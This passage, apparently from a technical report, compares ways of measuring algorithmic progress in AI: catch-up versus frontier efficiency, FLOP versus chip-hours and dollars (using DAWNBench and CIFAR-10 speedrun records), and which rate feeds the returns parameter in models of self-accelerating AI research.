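| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |

The median over all the scores was 16-fold a year, or a halving about every three months. Scher got the higher figure, 57-fold a year or a halving every two months, by averaging the slopes, weighting each line by how much he trusted it and giving no weight to scores of 50 and above. His overall estimate was about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

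The line at a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Scher says that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. The two companies had been working at the same time with different methods, so the slope reflects a difference between them rather than a rate of progress. Choosing the model with the lowest compute also favours models whose compute Epoch AI underestimated, and Scher found and corrected some of these errors.

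Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result depended largely on two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people believe that their developers used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Shah thought there should be separate figures for catching up with companies like these and for catching up with the most efficient ones. He also thought the range of slopes showed the method was unreliable. Under one choice of data, the slowest slope implied that efficiency improved by only 15% a year, a factor of 1.15, while adding models with poorly known compute produced factors above 10^16.

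Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted estimate fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed out that the lines at 30, 35 and 40, which included neither model, gave estimates of 17- to 26-fold. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, but he thought the weighted estimate had fallen a lot given that really only one influential model had been removed. He preferred the median, which outliers affect less.

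The rerun resolves the objection about those two models but not the one about reliability. Shah still expected the slopes to overstate progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests and because test questions leak into training data. Many newer models also "reason" at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. In Scher's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute. But it produced around seven times as much text on the tests and may have cost more to run. Shah nevertheless agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up.

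Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. By September 2025, the least compute any model had used to reach a score of 65 was an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would reach that score with a twentieth of the compute, and Shah predicted roughly a thirteenth. Both forecasts had a deadline of 29 September 2026. Checking them requires compute estimates for the newest models and their scores on the same version of the index, whose tests Scher expected to change.

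The threefold and sixteenfold figures measure different things, so they don't show that followers progress five times as fast as leaders. The threefold figure covers earlier years, leaves out all training after the first stage and measures how well models predict text, while Scher used test scores. It also comes from an equation fitted to many models at once, much like Erdil and Besiroglu's, so it isn't a frontier rate. The gap between the figures reflects all these differences as well as any gains followers made from distillation, which Scher deliberately included.

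### Estimates with the compute held fixed

Forethought comes closer to separating the two rates. Using figures from *On the Origin*, apparently from an earlier version with larger totals, it reports that if compute grows as it did historically, efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rises 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. On these numbers, the frontier rate is almost twice the rate at a fixed scale, and even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. Both rates depend on the long extrapolation from small models, so their ratio is more of an illustration than a measurement.

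Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, studied the period after that switch. They combined published model designs with published text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that budget, six years of better data cut the required compute 12-fold, and six years of better designs cut it 3.7-fold. With both, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, which halved the required compute every 18 months.

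That is far slower than threefold a year. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains from better designs, some of which mainly keep very large runs stable. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less in large models. The first effect would make their result too low for the frontier and the second would make it too high, so we can't infer the frontier rate from it. Their result suggests that, without a change as large as the Transformer, the efficiency of small training runs has improved only slowly.

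A language model called nanochat gives a similar rate. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained it to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about 600 times less money than OpenAI spent on the original seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to better use of the chips. This leaves a factor of 40 for better algorithms and data, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months. These figures are rough guesses, so the match with the AlexNet series' 44-fold gain over seven years may be a coincidence. But both nanochat and the networks in the AlexNet series had to reach a level that was seven years old, and both rates are far slower than those reported for catching up with last year's best language models.

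Epoch AI's best guess is that the efficiency of language models, counting all stages of training, grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It attributes this speed to better data and to savings that grow with scale, and doubts that new designs alone could explain it. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet the two designs aren't very different.

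## Operations, hours or dollars

Nanochat matched GPT-2 for about 600 times less money but, by a rough estimate, with only 40 times fewer operations. The rest of the saving came from cheaper hardware and from keeping the chips in use more of the time.

### From operations to a bill

Three equations connect the units:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation)

dollars = chip-hours × price of a chip-hour

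wall-clock time = chip-hours / number of chips.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do in an hour if it never had to wait, and utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. Wall-clock time is how long the run takes from start to finish.

Suppose a training run needs 10^18 FLOP, a little less than it takes to train ResNet-50. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip (GPU) that many contest entrants used in 2018, has a peak speed of 125 trillion low-precision operations a second. At 20% utilisation it does 25 trillion a second, so the run takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 chip-hours. Amazon charged about $3 an hour for a V100 at the time, so the bill is about $34. Eight chips would finish in 83 minutes and 128 chips in about five, if utilisation stays at 20%. A drop to 10% would double the chip-hours and the bill without changing the FLOP count, while halving Amazon's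 price would change only the bill.

| Unit | What can reduce it |
|---|---|
| FLOP | Better methods |
| Chip-hours | Better methods, faster chips, higher utilisation |
| Dollars | Everything that reduces chip-hours, and lower prices |
| Wall-clock time | Everything that reduces chip-hours, and more chips |

Hernandez and Brown call dollars the unit that institutions eventually care about, but they count FLOP because they want to isolate the effect of algorithms. They also say that operations, rather than memory or communication between chips, usually limited their own research. Where operations are the limit, which isn't always the case, a method that saves operations should cut hours by about the same proportion.

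### Ten days to under three minutes

Most of the public evidence on hours and dollars comes from DAWNBench, a contest that a Stanford University research group ran from November 2017. To enter a network for ImageNet, a team had to train it to 93% top-5 accuracy, almost exactly ResNet-50's level. The organisers ranked entries separately by training time and by the cost of renting the machines. According to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, they stopped accepting entries on 27 March 2020 to concentrate on a successor called MLPerf. The table shows some entries from Stanford DAWN's full list.

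| Date | Network | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323.39 |
| October 2017 | ResNet-152 | 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 |
| January 2018 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 14 hours 38 minutes | $358.22 |
| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 2 hours 57 minutes | $72.40 |
| April 2018 | ResNet-50 | Half of a Google TPU Pod | 31 minutes | – |
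| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | 1 Google Cloud TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |
| September 2018 | ResNet-50 | 128 V100 GPUs | 18 minutes 6 seconds | $118.07 |
| February 2019 | ResNet-50 | 8 V100 GPUs | 1 hour 45 minutes | $42.66 |
| March 2020 | ResNet-50 | 1 Alibaba Cloud machine | 21 minutes 38 seconds | $7.43 |
| March 2020 | ResNet-50 | 16 Alibaba Cloud machines | 2 minutes 38 seconds | $14.42 |

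The best time fell more than 5,000-fold in two and a half years. Some of the fastest entries have no price because the public couldn't rent the hardware, so the cost ranking leaves them out.

Hernandez and Brown report a 184-fold fall in cost, from $2,323 to $12.60. They date the $12.60 run to September 2017, but that was before the contest began, and the results list has it in September 2018. The starting point is also open to choice. The organisers made both of the October 2017 runs themselves, to give entrants something to beat, and Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, starts from the one that cost $1,112.64. The fall from there to $12.60 is 88-fold. (Petrik gives that run's time as 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes, apparently borrowing the hours and minutes from the other run. The 477-fold speed-up he reports for April 2018 matches the listed time of 10 days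 and 4 hours.)

Both starting costs may be wrong. Stanford DAWN lists several runs on a single K80 in the contest's results for a smaller set of images, and these work out at $0.90 an hour. Eight K80s should then cost $7.20 an hour, but the eight-K80 run in the table works out at $4.56. The M60 run works out at exactly $7.20, although a machine a quarter of the size cost $1.14 an hour, which implies $4.56. Somebody probably swapped the two hourly prices. If so, the two runs cost about $1,471 and $1,757, and the fall to $12.60 was between 117-fold and 139-fold. If somebody swapped the machine names instead, the listed costs are right.

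### Why 184 and 10 don't divide

At almost the same accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found a 10-fold fall in operations. Dividing 184 by 10 doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, prices and utilisation, because the two falls cover different changes of model. The 10-fold fall compares ResNet-50, from December 2015, with EfficientNet-b1, from May 2019. The 184-fold fall took eleven months and ended with a run that trained ResNet-50, so it includes none of the improvement from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet. It does include the switch from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50, which has about a third as many layers. That switch also saved operations, but the saving isn't part of the 10-fold fall.

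Entries on the same type of machine allow a better breakdown. In April 2018, Google trained ResNet-50 on a Cloud TPU in 8 hours and 53 minutes for $58.53. Five months later, it trained the same network on the same listed hardware in 2 hours and 45 minutes for $12.60. The cost fell 4.6-fold because the training time fell 3.2-fold and the hourly price fell from about $6.60 to $4.60. Software can matter just as much. Google's run in March 2018 had taken 12 hours and 27 minutes, and Petrik attributes the 1.4-fold speed-up by April to a newer version of TensorFlow, the software library it used.

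Dollar figures also depend on the rental contract. The April 2018 entry from the teaching and research group fast.ai, trained on eight V100s, officially cost $72.40. insideHPC's *Fast.ai Trains Neural Net in Record Time with Super Convergence* (2018) reports that Jeremy Howard of fast.ai put the real cost at $25, because the group had used Amazon's "spot" machines. These are about 70% cheaper than regular ones, according to Howard's *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018). At $25, the run would have beaten the official winner on cost, a Google entry at $49.30. In early 2019, two teams trained ResNet-50 in nearly the same time, one for $42.66 on Amazon's machines and the other for $20.89 on Microsoft's, a difference that had almost nothing to do with how well either team trained its network.

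Fitting a halving time to the 184-fold fall gives about six weeks, but that would be a poor basis for a forecast. After September 2018, the lowest cost fell only 1.7-fold in 18 months, to $7.43 in March 2020, which is a halving about every two years. That is close to the rate at which computation gets cheaper under Moore's law. Much of the earlier fall presumably came from replacing the oversized network and old chips that made the initial cost high.

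EfficientNet could reach about this accuracy with far fewer operations than ResNet-50, but all four ImageNet entries dated after May 2019 used ResNet-50. Teams may have preferred a network they had already spent months tuning. Still, if EfficientNet's large saving in operations had meant an equally large saving in hours or dollars, somebody would probably have used it to win.

### Buying time with more chips

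Wall-clock time is the easiest unit to improve without any progress. In March 2020, an Alibaba team ran the same network and software on one machine and on sixteen. The larger run was 8.2 times faster but cost 1.9 times as much, since sixteen machines did roughly the work of eight.

The best-known example compares fast.ai's runs on eight and 128 V100s. The official time for the eight-chip run is 2 hours and 57 minutes, and *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses* agrees with it. The 128-chip run took 18 minutes, so it was 9.8 times faster and used 1.6 times as many GPU-hours, 38.6 against 23.7. Lambda's *Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server* gives 3.27 hours for the eight-chip run, which would make the larger run 11 times faster for about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours.

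Even this understates the efficiency lost by using more chips, because the team had improved its methods between the two runs. By September 2018, it could train the network in under 30 minutes on 32 V100s, using only 15.9 GPU-hours. The next table compares its three large entries from that month.

| V100 GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 29 minutes 43 seconds | 15.9 | $48.48 |
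| 64 | 18 minutes 53 seconds | 20.1 | $61.63 |
| 128 | 18 minutes 6 seconds | 38.6 | $118.07 |

Doubling the chips from 64 to 128 cut training time by 47 seconds and nearly doubled the cost. The 128-chip run used a different version of the software, so the number of chips may not explain the whole gap. But the run that held the speed record was clearly far from the cheapest way to train the network.

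Extra chips are wasteful partly because they have to communicate. Each chip processes its share of a group of images, and then all the chips exchange the parameter changes they have calculated before the next step can begin. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018), written by the contest's organisers, reports that ResNet-50 training spent up to 18% of its time on communication within one eight-GPU machine, but 53% when it ran across several machines. For another type of network, the share reached 77% on rented machines.

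A second loss shows up even in the FLOP count. To keep many chips busy, teams train on more images at a time, so the network's parameters change less often and it needs more epochs. Coleman and colleagues give an example from MLPerf's first round, which ended in December 2018. A single machine with eight V100s trained ResNet-50 in 63 epochs, while 80 such machines took 82 epochs, about 30% more operations. The 80 machines processed images 28 times faster but reached the target accuracy only 22 times sooner.

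MLPerf covers more tasks than DAWNBench, and its first round fixed both the network and the training rule, so teams could adjust only some of the settings. This made it a fairer test of hardware but a much worse measure of algorithmic progress. A new record under those rules probably comes from faster chips, better software or more machines, because a team that invented a better network couldn't use it in its entry.

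### Lucky runs and idle chips

A contest time is useful only if it can be repeated. Coleman and colleagues reran the best ImageNet entries available on public machines, most of them five times. The standard deviation of an entry's training time was at most about 12% of its average, so a twofold difference between two systems is easy to detect, but a 10% difference may be luck. Most of the variation came from the number of epochs needed, as the time per epoch hardly changed.

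Two of fast.ai's entries didn't always reach 93% accuracy. The one on eight V100s succeeded in 80% of runs and the one on 32 in 60%. The official cost covers only a successful run, but at the 60% rate, someone who started again after each failure would pay for about 1.7 runs, on average, to get one success.

Entrants could also have tuned their networks so closely to ImageNet's test that the networks did worse on other photographs. To check this, Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 photographs from Flickr, covering 886 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The standard ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library got 92.2% top-5 accuracy on them, and the contest networks got between 91.3% and 92.6%, so the fast training methods lowered accuracy on new images by at most about a point. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* adds that when the organisers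 adapted one contest network and the standard one to other tasks, the contest network did 1.87% worse at recognising bird species but about as well on two easier tasks.

The choice of target accuracy mattered more. The same analysis compared training times for targets from 90% to 93% and found that tuning a run to reach a lower target quickly can stop it from ever reaching a higher one, so the organisers recommend a high threshold. This is direct ImageNet evidence that savings at one accuracy need not carry over to another only a few points away, but the evidence is limited because the range is narrow and the tuning was deliberate.

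The contest networks also used their hardware well below its capacity. GPUs ran at as little as a tenth of their peak speed. A V100 training ResNet-50 at ordinary precision reached 7.6 trillion operations a second, out of a possible 15.7 trillion. fast.ai's low-precision version spent about 85% of its time on routines that didn't use the chip's fastest circuits. Google's TPUs did better, with 45% utilisation for ResNet-50 and 31% for AmoebaNet, a network found by architecture search.

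Erdil and Besiroglu usually assume 30% utilisation. Because utilisation varies this much, their assumption could make a FLOP estimate three times too high for a network trained at 10%, or a third too low for one trained at 45%.

Operations such as batch normalization cause some of the idle time. They do little arithmetic on each number but have to read it from memory and write it back, so the chip mostly waits while they run. Coleman and colleagues found that removing batch normalization and another simple operation let the chip do about 20% more arithmetic operations a second. Batch normalization almost certainly still saves time overall, but less than you would expect from the FLOP count.

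### Races on fixed hardware

A speedrun is an open contest to train to a fixed accuracy in the least time, usually on fixed hardware. When the type and number of chips are fixed, entrants can't win by renting more machines, and price cuts make no difference. They can win only through better methods or higher utilisation.

The best-documented speedrun for images uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes the rules. The clock starts when the program first accesses the training images and stops when it has classified the test images. Accuracy must average at least 94% over repeated runs, so one lucky run doesn't qualify. DAWNBench also used a 94% target for CIFAR-10, and a person scored about 94% on the same images in 2011.

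To compare entries, Jordan converts their times to seconds on one A100, a newer Nvidia chip. DAWNBench's final winner took 10 seconds on eight V100s in 2019, or about 32 A100-seconds. It was a modified version of David Page's program, which took 26 seconds on one V100, or about 10.4 A100-seconds. The contest's fastest entry therefore used about three times as much chip time as the program it was based on. A programmer known as tysam-code cut the time to 6.3 A100-seconds in 2023, and Jordan cut it to 3.29 in 2024.

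From Page to Jordan, the time fell 3.2-fold in about five years, halving roughly every three years. The operations needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved much faster, every 16 months. But the best single-V100 entry of April 2018 took 5 minutes and 41 seconds, 13 times as long as Page's program in 2019, so a halving time measured from 2018 would be much shorter. The later slowdown may mean that good ideas were running out, or just that fewer people were competing once DAWNBench had closed.

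Earlier comparisons of chip time can mislead too. When Page first beat fast.ai's CIFAR-10 record, using one V100 instead of eight and less than half the time, Lambda's *ResNet9* described this as a more than 16-fold gain in FLOP efficiency. The 16-fold drop was in chip time, and much of it came from the weak baseline. fast.ai also had a single-V100 entry that took 6 minutes and 45 seconds, and Page's official time of 75 seconds was only 5.4 times faster than that.

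Jordan reports how much each change helped when he added it to the ones before. The last step changes the software and leaves the mathematics the same.

| Change | Epochs to 94% | A100-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 45 | 18.3 |
| Set the first layer from image statistics | 21 | 8.0 |
| Start later layers by passing their input on unchanged | 18 | 6.8 |
| Train some batch-normalization parameters 64 times faster | 13.5 | 5.1 |
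| Use the Lookahead optimiser | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| Average six views of each test image | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Alternate the mirroring of training images | 9.9 | 3.83 |
| Compile the program | 9.9 | 3.29 |

The largest gain comes from the first layer. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, which makes much of their information redundant. The first layer's starting values remove this redundancy, and most of them then stay fixed, so the network doesn't have to learn to do this itself.

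Averaging predictions over six views of each test image shortens training, but the network has to process every test image six times. The race counts this extra computation for only 10,000 test images. In a product that classifies billions of photographs, the same method would probably add far more computation than it saved.

Compilation translates the program into a form that uses the chip better. It reduced training time by 14%. Training still took 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP, but the chip's speed rose from about 94 trillion operations a second to 109 trillion. Without compilation, the gain over Page is 2.7-fold, and the halving time is about three and a half years.

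Progress measured in FLOP can also leave training time unchanged. Jordan found small design changes that cut the FLOP of his 96%-accurate version by almost 20% without making it any faster on an A100. Training on smaller groups of images also saves operations but not time.

His three versions also show that the increase in compute needed for higher accuracy depends on the unit. The 96% version needs 20 times as many operations as the 94% version but only 12 to 14 times as much time, because larger networks use more of the chip's capacity.

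Counting FLOP also allows a comparison with a much older program. The most accurate CIFAR-10 method in 2011 reached 80.5% and used 26 times as many operations as Jordan's 94% version. The 26-fold saving is a lower bound on catch-up progress, since reaching only 80.5% today would take far less compute than Jordan's version uses.

### Do the tricks work on ImageNet?

A method tuned for ten categories of tiny images might not help on other datasets. Jordan tested one of his tricks, the alternating flip, on ImageNet. Researchers usually mirror each training image with a 50% chance in every epoch, so about half of the images appear in the same orientation in two consecutive epochs. Jordan mirrors half of the images at random in the first epoch, then reverses every image's orientation in each later epoch, so any two consecutive epochs include both versions of each image.

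He trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet in this way. With light cropping, which trains on large random squares of each photograph, 16 epochs with the alternating flip gave 65.87% top-1 accuracy when he also averaged several views of each test image. Ordinary random flips gave 65.63% after 16 epochs and 65.80% after 20, so they would need over 25% more epochs to match the alternating flip. With the heavier cropping that is standard on ImageNet, the alternating flip gave no clear benefit, and neither did flipping the images at all, so typical ImageNet training would gain little from the method.

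On CIFAR-10, the trick's benefit grew with the length of training. Without extra views at test time, the speed-up rose from 15% in 10-epoch runs to 27% at 20 epochs, 38% at 40 and 102% at 80. With extra views, it rose from 5% to 36% at 40 epochs, then dipped slightly. This is another case of a saving that is larger in longer runs, and one of the few from image classification.

Jordan also ran his 96% version on three other sets of small images without changing its settings. It matched or beat the best published results he could find for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it scored 79.3% against ResNet-18's 77.5%. His version used extra views of each test image and ResNet-18 didn't, so the comparison somewhat favors his version. These results suggest that he didn't overfit the method to CIFAR-10, but they don't show how well most of the tricks would work on ImageNet's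 larger photographs.

DAWNBench contains something close to an ImageNet speedrun. Three teams trained ResNet-50 on the same type of Amazon machine with eight V100s, in 14 hours and 38 minutes in January 2018, 2 hours and 57 minutes in April 2018, and 1 hour and 45 minutes in February 2019. Training time fell 8.4-fold in 13 months, halving about every four months, which is several times faster than the fall in operations at about this accuracy. Some of the speedup came from making better use of the chips' fast circuits, and such gains are limited because utilisation can't go above 100%.

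The rest came from better training. fast.ai started with small versions of the photographs and enlarged them as training went on, so early epochs took fewer operations. For its later record, Howard's team also stopped cropping test photographs to squares, which reduced the time to reach 93% by 23%. Using the whole photograph mostly improves the trained network's test accuracy rather than how fast it learns. An operation count would include the savings from both changes, but not those from faster software.

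### Which unit for which question

Operations are still the best unit for comparing methods that are years apart, because chips from 2012 and 2019 do very different amounts of computation in an hour. Operation counts are least reliable when the newer method uses operations that chips perform slowly, and it helps to check them against running times on the same hardware.

Wall-clock time matters most to researchers who are waiting for results. Jordan gives the example of a change that raises CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.02 points. Results vary so much from run to run that confirming the change would take about 133 runs. Those runs would take 11 hours on one GPU with standard five-minute training, but a little over 7 minutes with his method. Faster experiments could speed up research even if each one used as many operations as before.

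Chip-hours are the natural unit for a lab that can't get more chips, which is the situation Tadepalli assumes. If rental prices fell by half, the lab's bills would change but the number of automated researchers it could run would not. Better utilisation would let it run more of them, but a lab that already gets 30% of its chips' peak speed can gain at most another factor of 3.3 this way.

Dollars are the right unit for asking who can afford to train or use a network, but they are a poor guide to what researchers have discovered unless one separates out the effects of prices and hardware.

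### The price of a score today

Recent work that measures progress in dollars mostly covers the cost of using language models, not of training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for models that had been tested on graduate-level science, mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) that each model read and wrote during a test by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. The science test has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and the software test has only 21 prices for 19 models.

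Using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, they then estimated that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When they included all models, the price fell almost half as fast.

Other researchers had reported that the price per token at a given level of performance was falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their own estimate is lower partly because newer models write much more text before answering. A model can charge less per token and still cost more per test. (The earlier study also covered the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.)

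To find out how much of the fall was due to algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware, and a fall in price is less likely to come from shrinking profits. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. This is a broad measure of algorithmic progress, since it includes better data and distillation. It probably also includes software that keeps chips busier, because dividing by hardware prices doesn't remove changes in utilisation. The threefold rate matches the estimate for pre-training in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, but the two describe different costs in mostly different years.

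Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science test, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest, a difference mostly hidden by a single rate for "the price of AI". Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may lower prices more for high scores.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science test rose only about half as fast when they held the price of a test run constant.

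## Which rate a model of self-accelerating AI research needs

A lab whose AI systems do its research can use better software to run more copies of its current AI or to train a smarter one on the same chips. The number of copies depends on how fast the compute needed to run an AI of a given ability falls, which is a form of catch-up efficiency. Training a smarter AI depends on getting more out of the lab's largest training runs, which is closer to frontier efficiency. Forecasters often start from image classification when they estimate the returns parameter r, but neither of the field's two published rates exactly matches either use.

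### The feedback loop

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the usual model, which adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^−β.

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, E is the research effort going into it at a given time, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.

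If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to efficiency, so E = c × A, where c is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, and progress speeds up. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The returns parameter r is λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

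Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If this pattern continues, the total time approaches eight months but never exceeds it, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite by then. In the long run, the two cases correspond to an r of about 0.6 and 1.7.

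Real software has limits, so r must eventually fall to zero. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

Researchers can estimate r from data on the years before automation. If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. This estimate requires a rate of progress that matches the A in the feedback loop and a measure of effort that matches that rate of progress.

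### More copies of the same AI

In Epoch AI's version of the model, A is the amount of human-level research that a given number of operations can produce. If the AI's ability stays the same, A rises only when each copy of the AI takes less compute to run. In image classification, the matching measure is the inference compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, which halved every 13 to 15 months in Hernandez and Brown's two comparisons.

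This is a good use for catch-up efficiency, and some of the usual objections to it matter less here. For example, a lab that wants more copies already has the larger AI to use as a teacher, so savings from distillation belong in A.

The 16-month and nine-month rates both describe training efficiency. Epoch AI warns that its vision data therefore aren't an exact match for the model, and that r = 1 may not be an important threshold when A measures training efficiency.

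Converting a gain in training efficiency into a gain in running efficiency can lower r. Training compute scales with network size times the amount of data. Under the Chinchilla rule, these grow together, so a method that needs a quarter of the training compute may reach the same ability with half the data and a network half as large. Running that network would take half the compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates on similar grounds that a fourfold gain in training efficiency gives a two- to fourfold gain in running efficiency. At the low end, r for making copies is half of r for training. Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for training and for running networks fell at similar rates suggests a smaller correction, but that finding comes from networks designed to run with little compute.

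More copies may also help very little if the AI isn't good enough. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Modeling only the number of copies requires assuming that the AI can already do every part of the research.

### A smarter AI on the same chips

If a new method doubles training efficiency, the lab can also keep using all its chips and train an AI with twice the effective compute. The result is a more capable AI, so the modeller needs to know how much efficiency improves in training runs that use all the lab's chips.

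A model of a lab with a fixed number of chips should use the rate of improvement at a constant compute budget, near the largest run the lab can do. This differs a little from frontier efficiency as researchers have estimated it. Past record results used more and more compute, which moved the frontier to scales where some new methods had a larger advantage, and a lab with fixed chips can't move to larger scales.

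The AlexNet series doesn't measure this either, because it holds accuracy constant while the training runs get smaller over time. For the smarter AI, compute should stay constant while accuracy rises. The two approaches give different rates when a method's savings depend on scale, as the Transformer's do. The nine-month rate comes from an equation that largely leaves out this dependence.

A modeller also has to decide how many extra copies of an AI would help research as much as a smarter AI would. Forethought estimates how many doublings of the number of copies would help as much as one doubling of effective training compute. It gets about 1.7 from toy experiments in machine learning and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and settles on 2, which means that doubling effective training compute helps research as much as quadrupling the number of copies.

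This factor is at least as important as the choice between nine and 16 months, and we know much less about it. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence might have a large effect on research, which would raise r, but that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. A single number may not capture both effects.

Forethought's earlier report argues that new abilities have mattered more than efficiency in practice, because most of AI's growing economic importance has come from things that older systems couldn't do. Developers were also more excited by the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly made the older model faster and cheaper. Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also ties forecasts of an intelligence explosion to efficiency at the frontier, although his own estimates are of catch-up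 efficiency. These are reasonable arguments for paying attention to the frontier, but they don't provide a rate.

A smarter AI needs a new training run, and a run of several months would delay a lab whose software was improving every week. Forethought suggests using part of the gains in training efficiency to shorten runs and the rest to increase effective compute. If training became 30 times as efficient, the lab could finish its run in a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute. In its later simulations, Forethought allows for shorter and shorter runs and finds that this hardly changes the results.

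### The same history, with r above or below 1

The table shows the doubling time of research effort divided by each of the two published halving times for images. The first row uses a made-up rate for effort. The second uses the number of researchers publishing on deep learning for vision, which doubled about every 13 months according to figures in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The third uses Hernandez and Brown's estimate that total investment in AI grew fivefold between 2012 and 2018.

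| Measure of effort | Doubling time of effort | r with a 16-month halving time | r with a nine-month halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed for illustration | 12 months | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Authors on deep learning for vision | 13 months | 0.8 | 1.45 |
| Total AI investment | 31 months | 1.9 | 3.4 |

In the first two rows, the 16-month rate implies that progress would fade, while the nine-month rate implies that it would accelerate. In the third row, both rates imply acceleration. The measure of effort therefore matters even more in this table than the measure of progress, but researchers have studied it much less.

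None of these values is a good estimate of r for automated research. They leave out the step from training to running an AI, the value of a smarter AI, and the effect of a fixed supply of chips.

### Where the published values come from

Most of these forecasts start from an r of about 1.4 for computer vision. Erdil and colleagues got it by combining the nine-month rate with the number of different authors on relevant papers. They counted a paper as relevant if OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, labels it as both "computer vision" and "deep learning".

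Simple division gives an r of 1.45. They prefer a statistical version of Jones's equation that lets progress vary randomly. They first assumed a 90% chance that r lay between about 0.03 and 37, then updated that estimate using only how fast efficiency had grown. This gave a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42.

That interval is surprisingly narrow for a calculation with one data point. The calculation takes the nine-month rate as exact, although Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval for it runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Dividing the 13-month doubling time for the number of authors by the ends of that interval gives an r from 0.5 to 3.7. Erdil and colleagues also say that the result is sensitive to their starting assumptions, and that they can't test whether the model fits because they have no data left to test it on.

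They discuss both Hernandez and Brown's approach and the one that produced the nine-month rate, and call neither "completely satisfactory". They use the nine-month rate without explaining why. That rate is based on data from more years and many more networks, which may justify the choice, but the 16-month rate would have lowered the simple estimate to 0.8.

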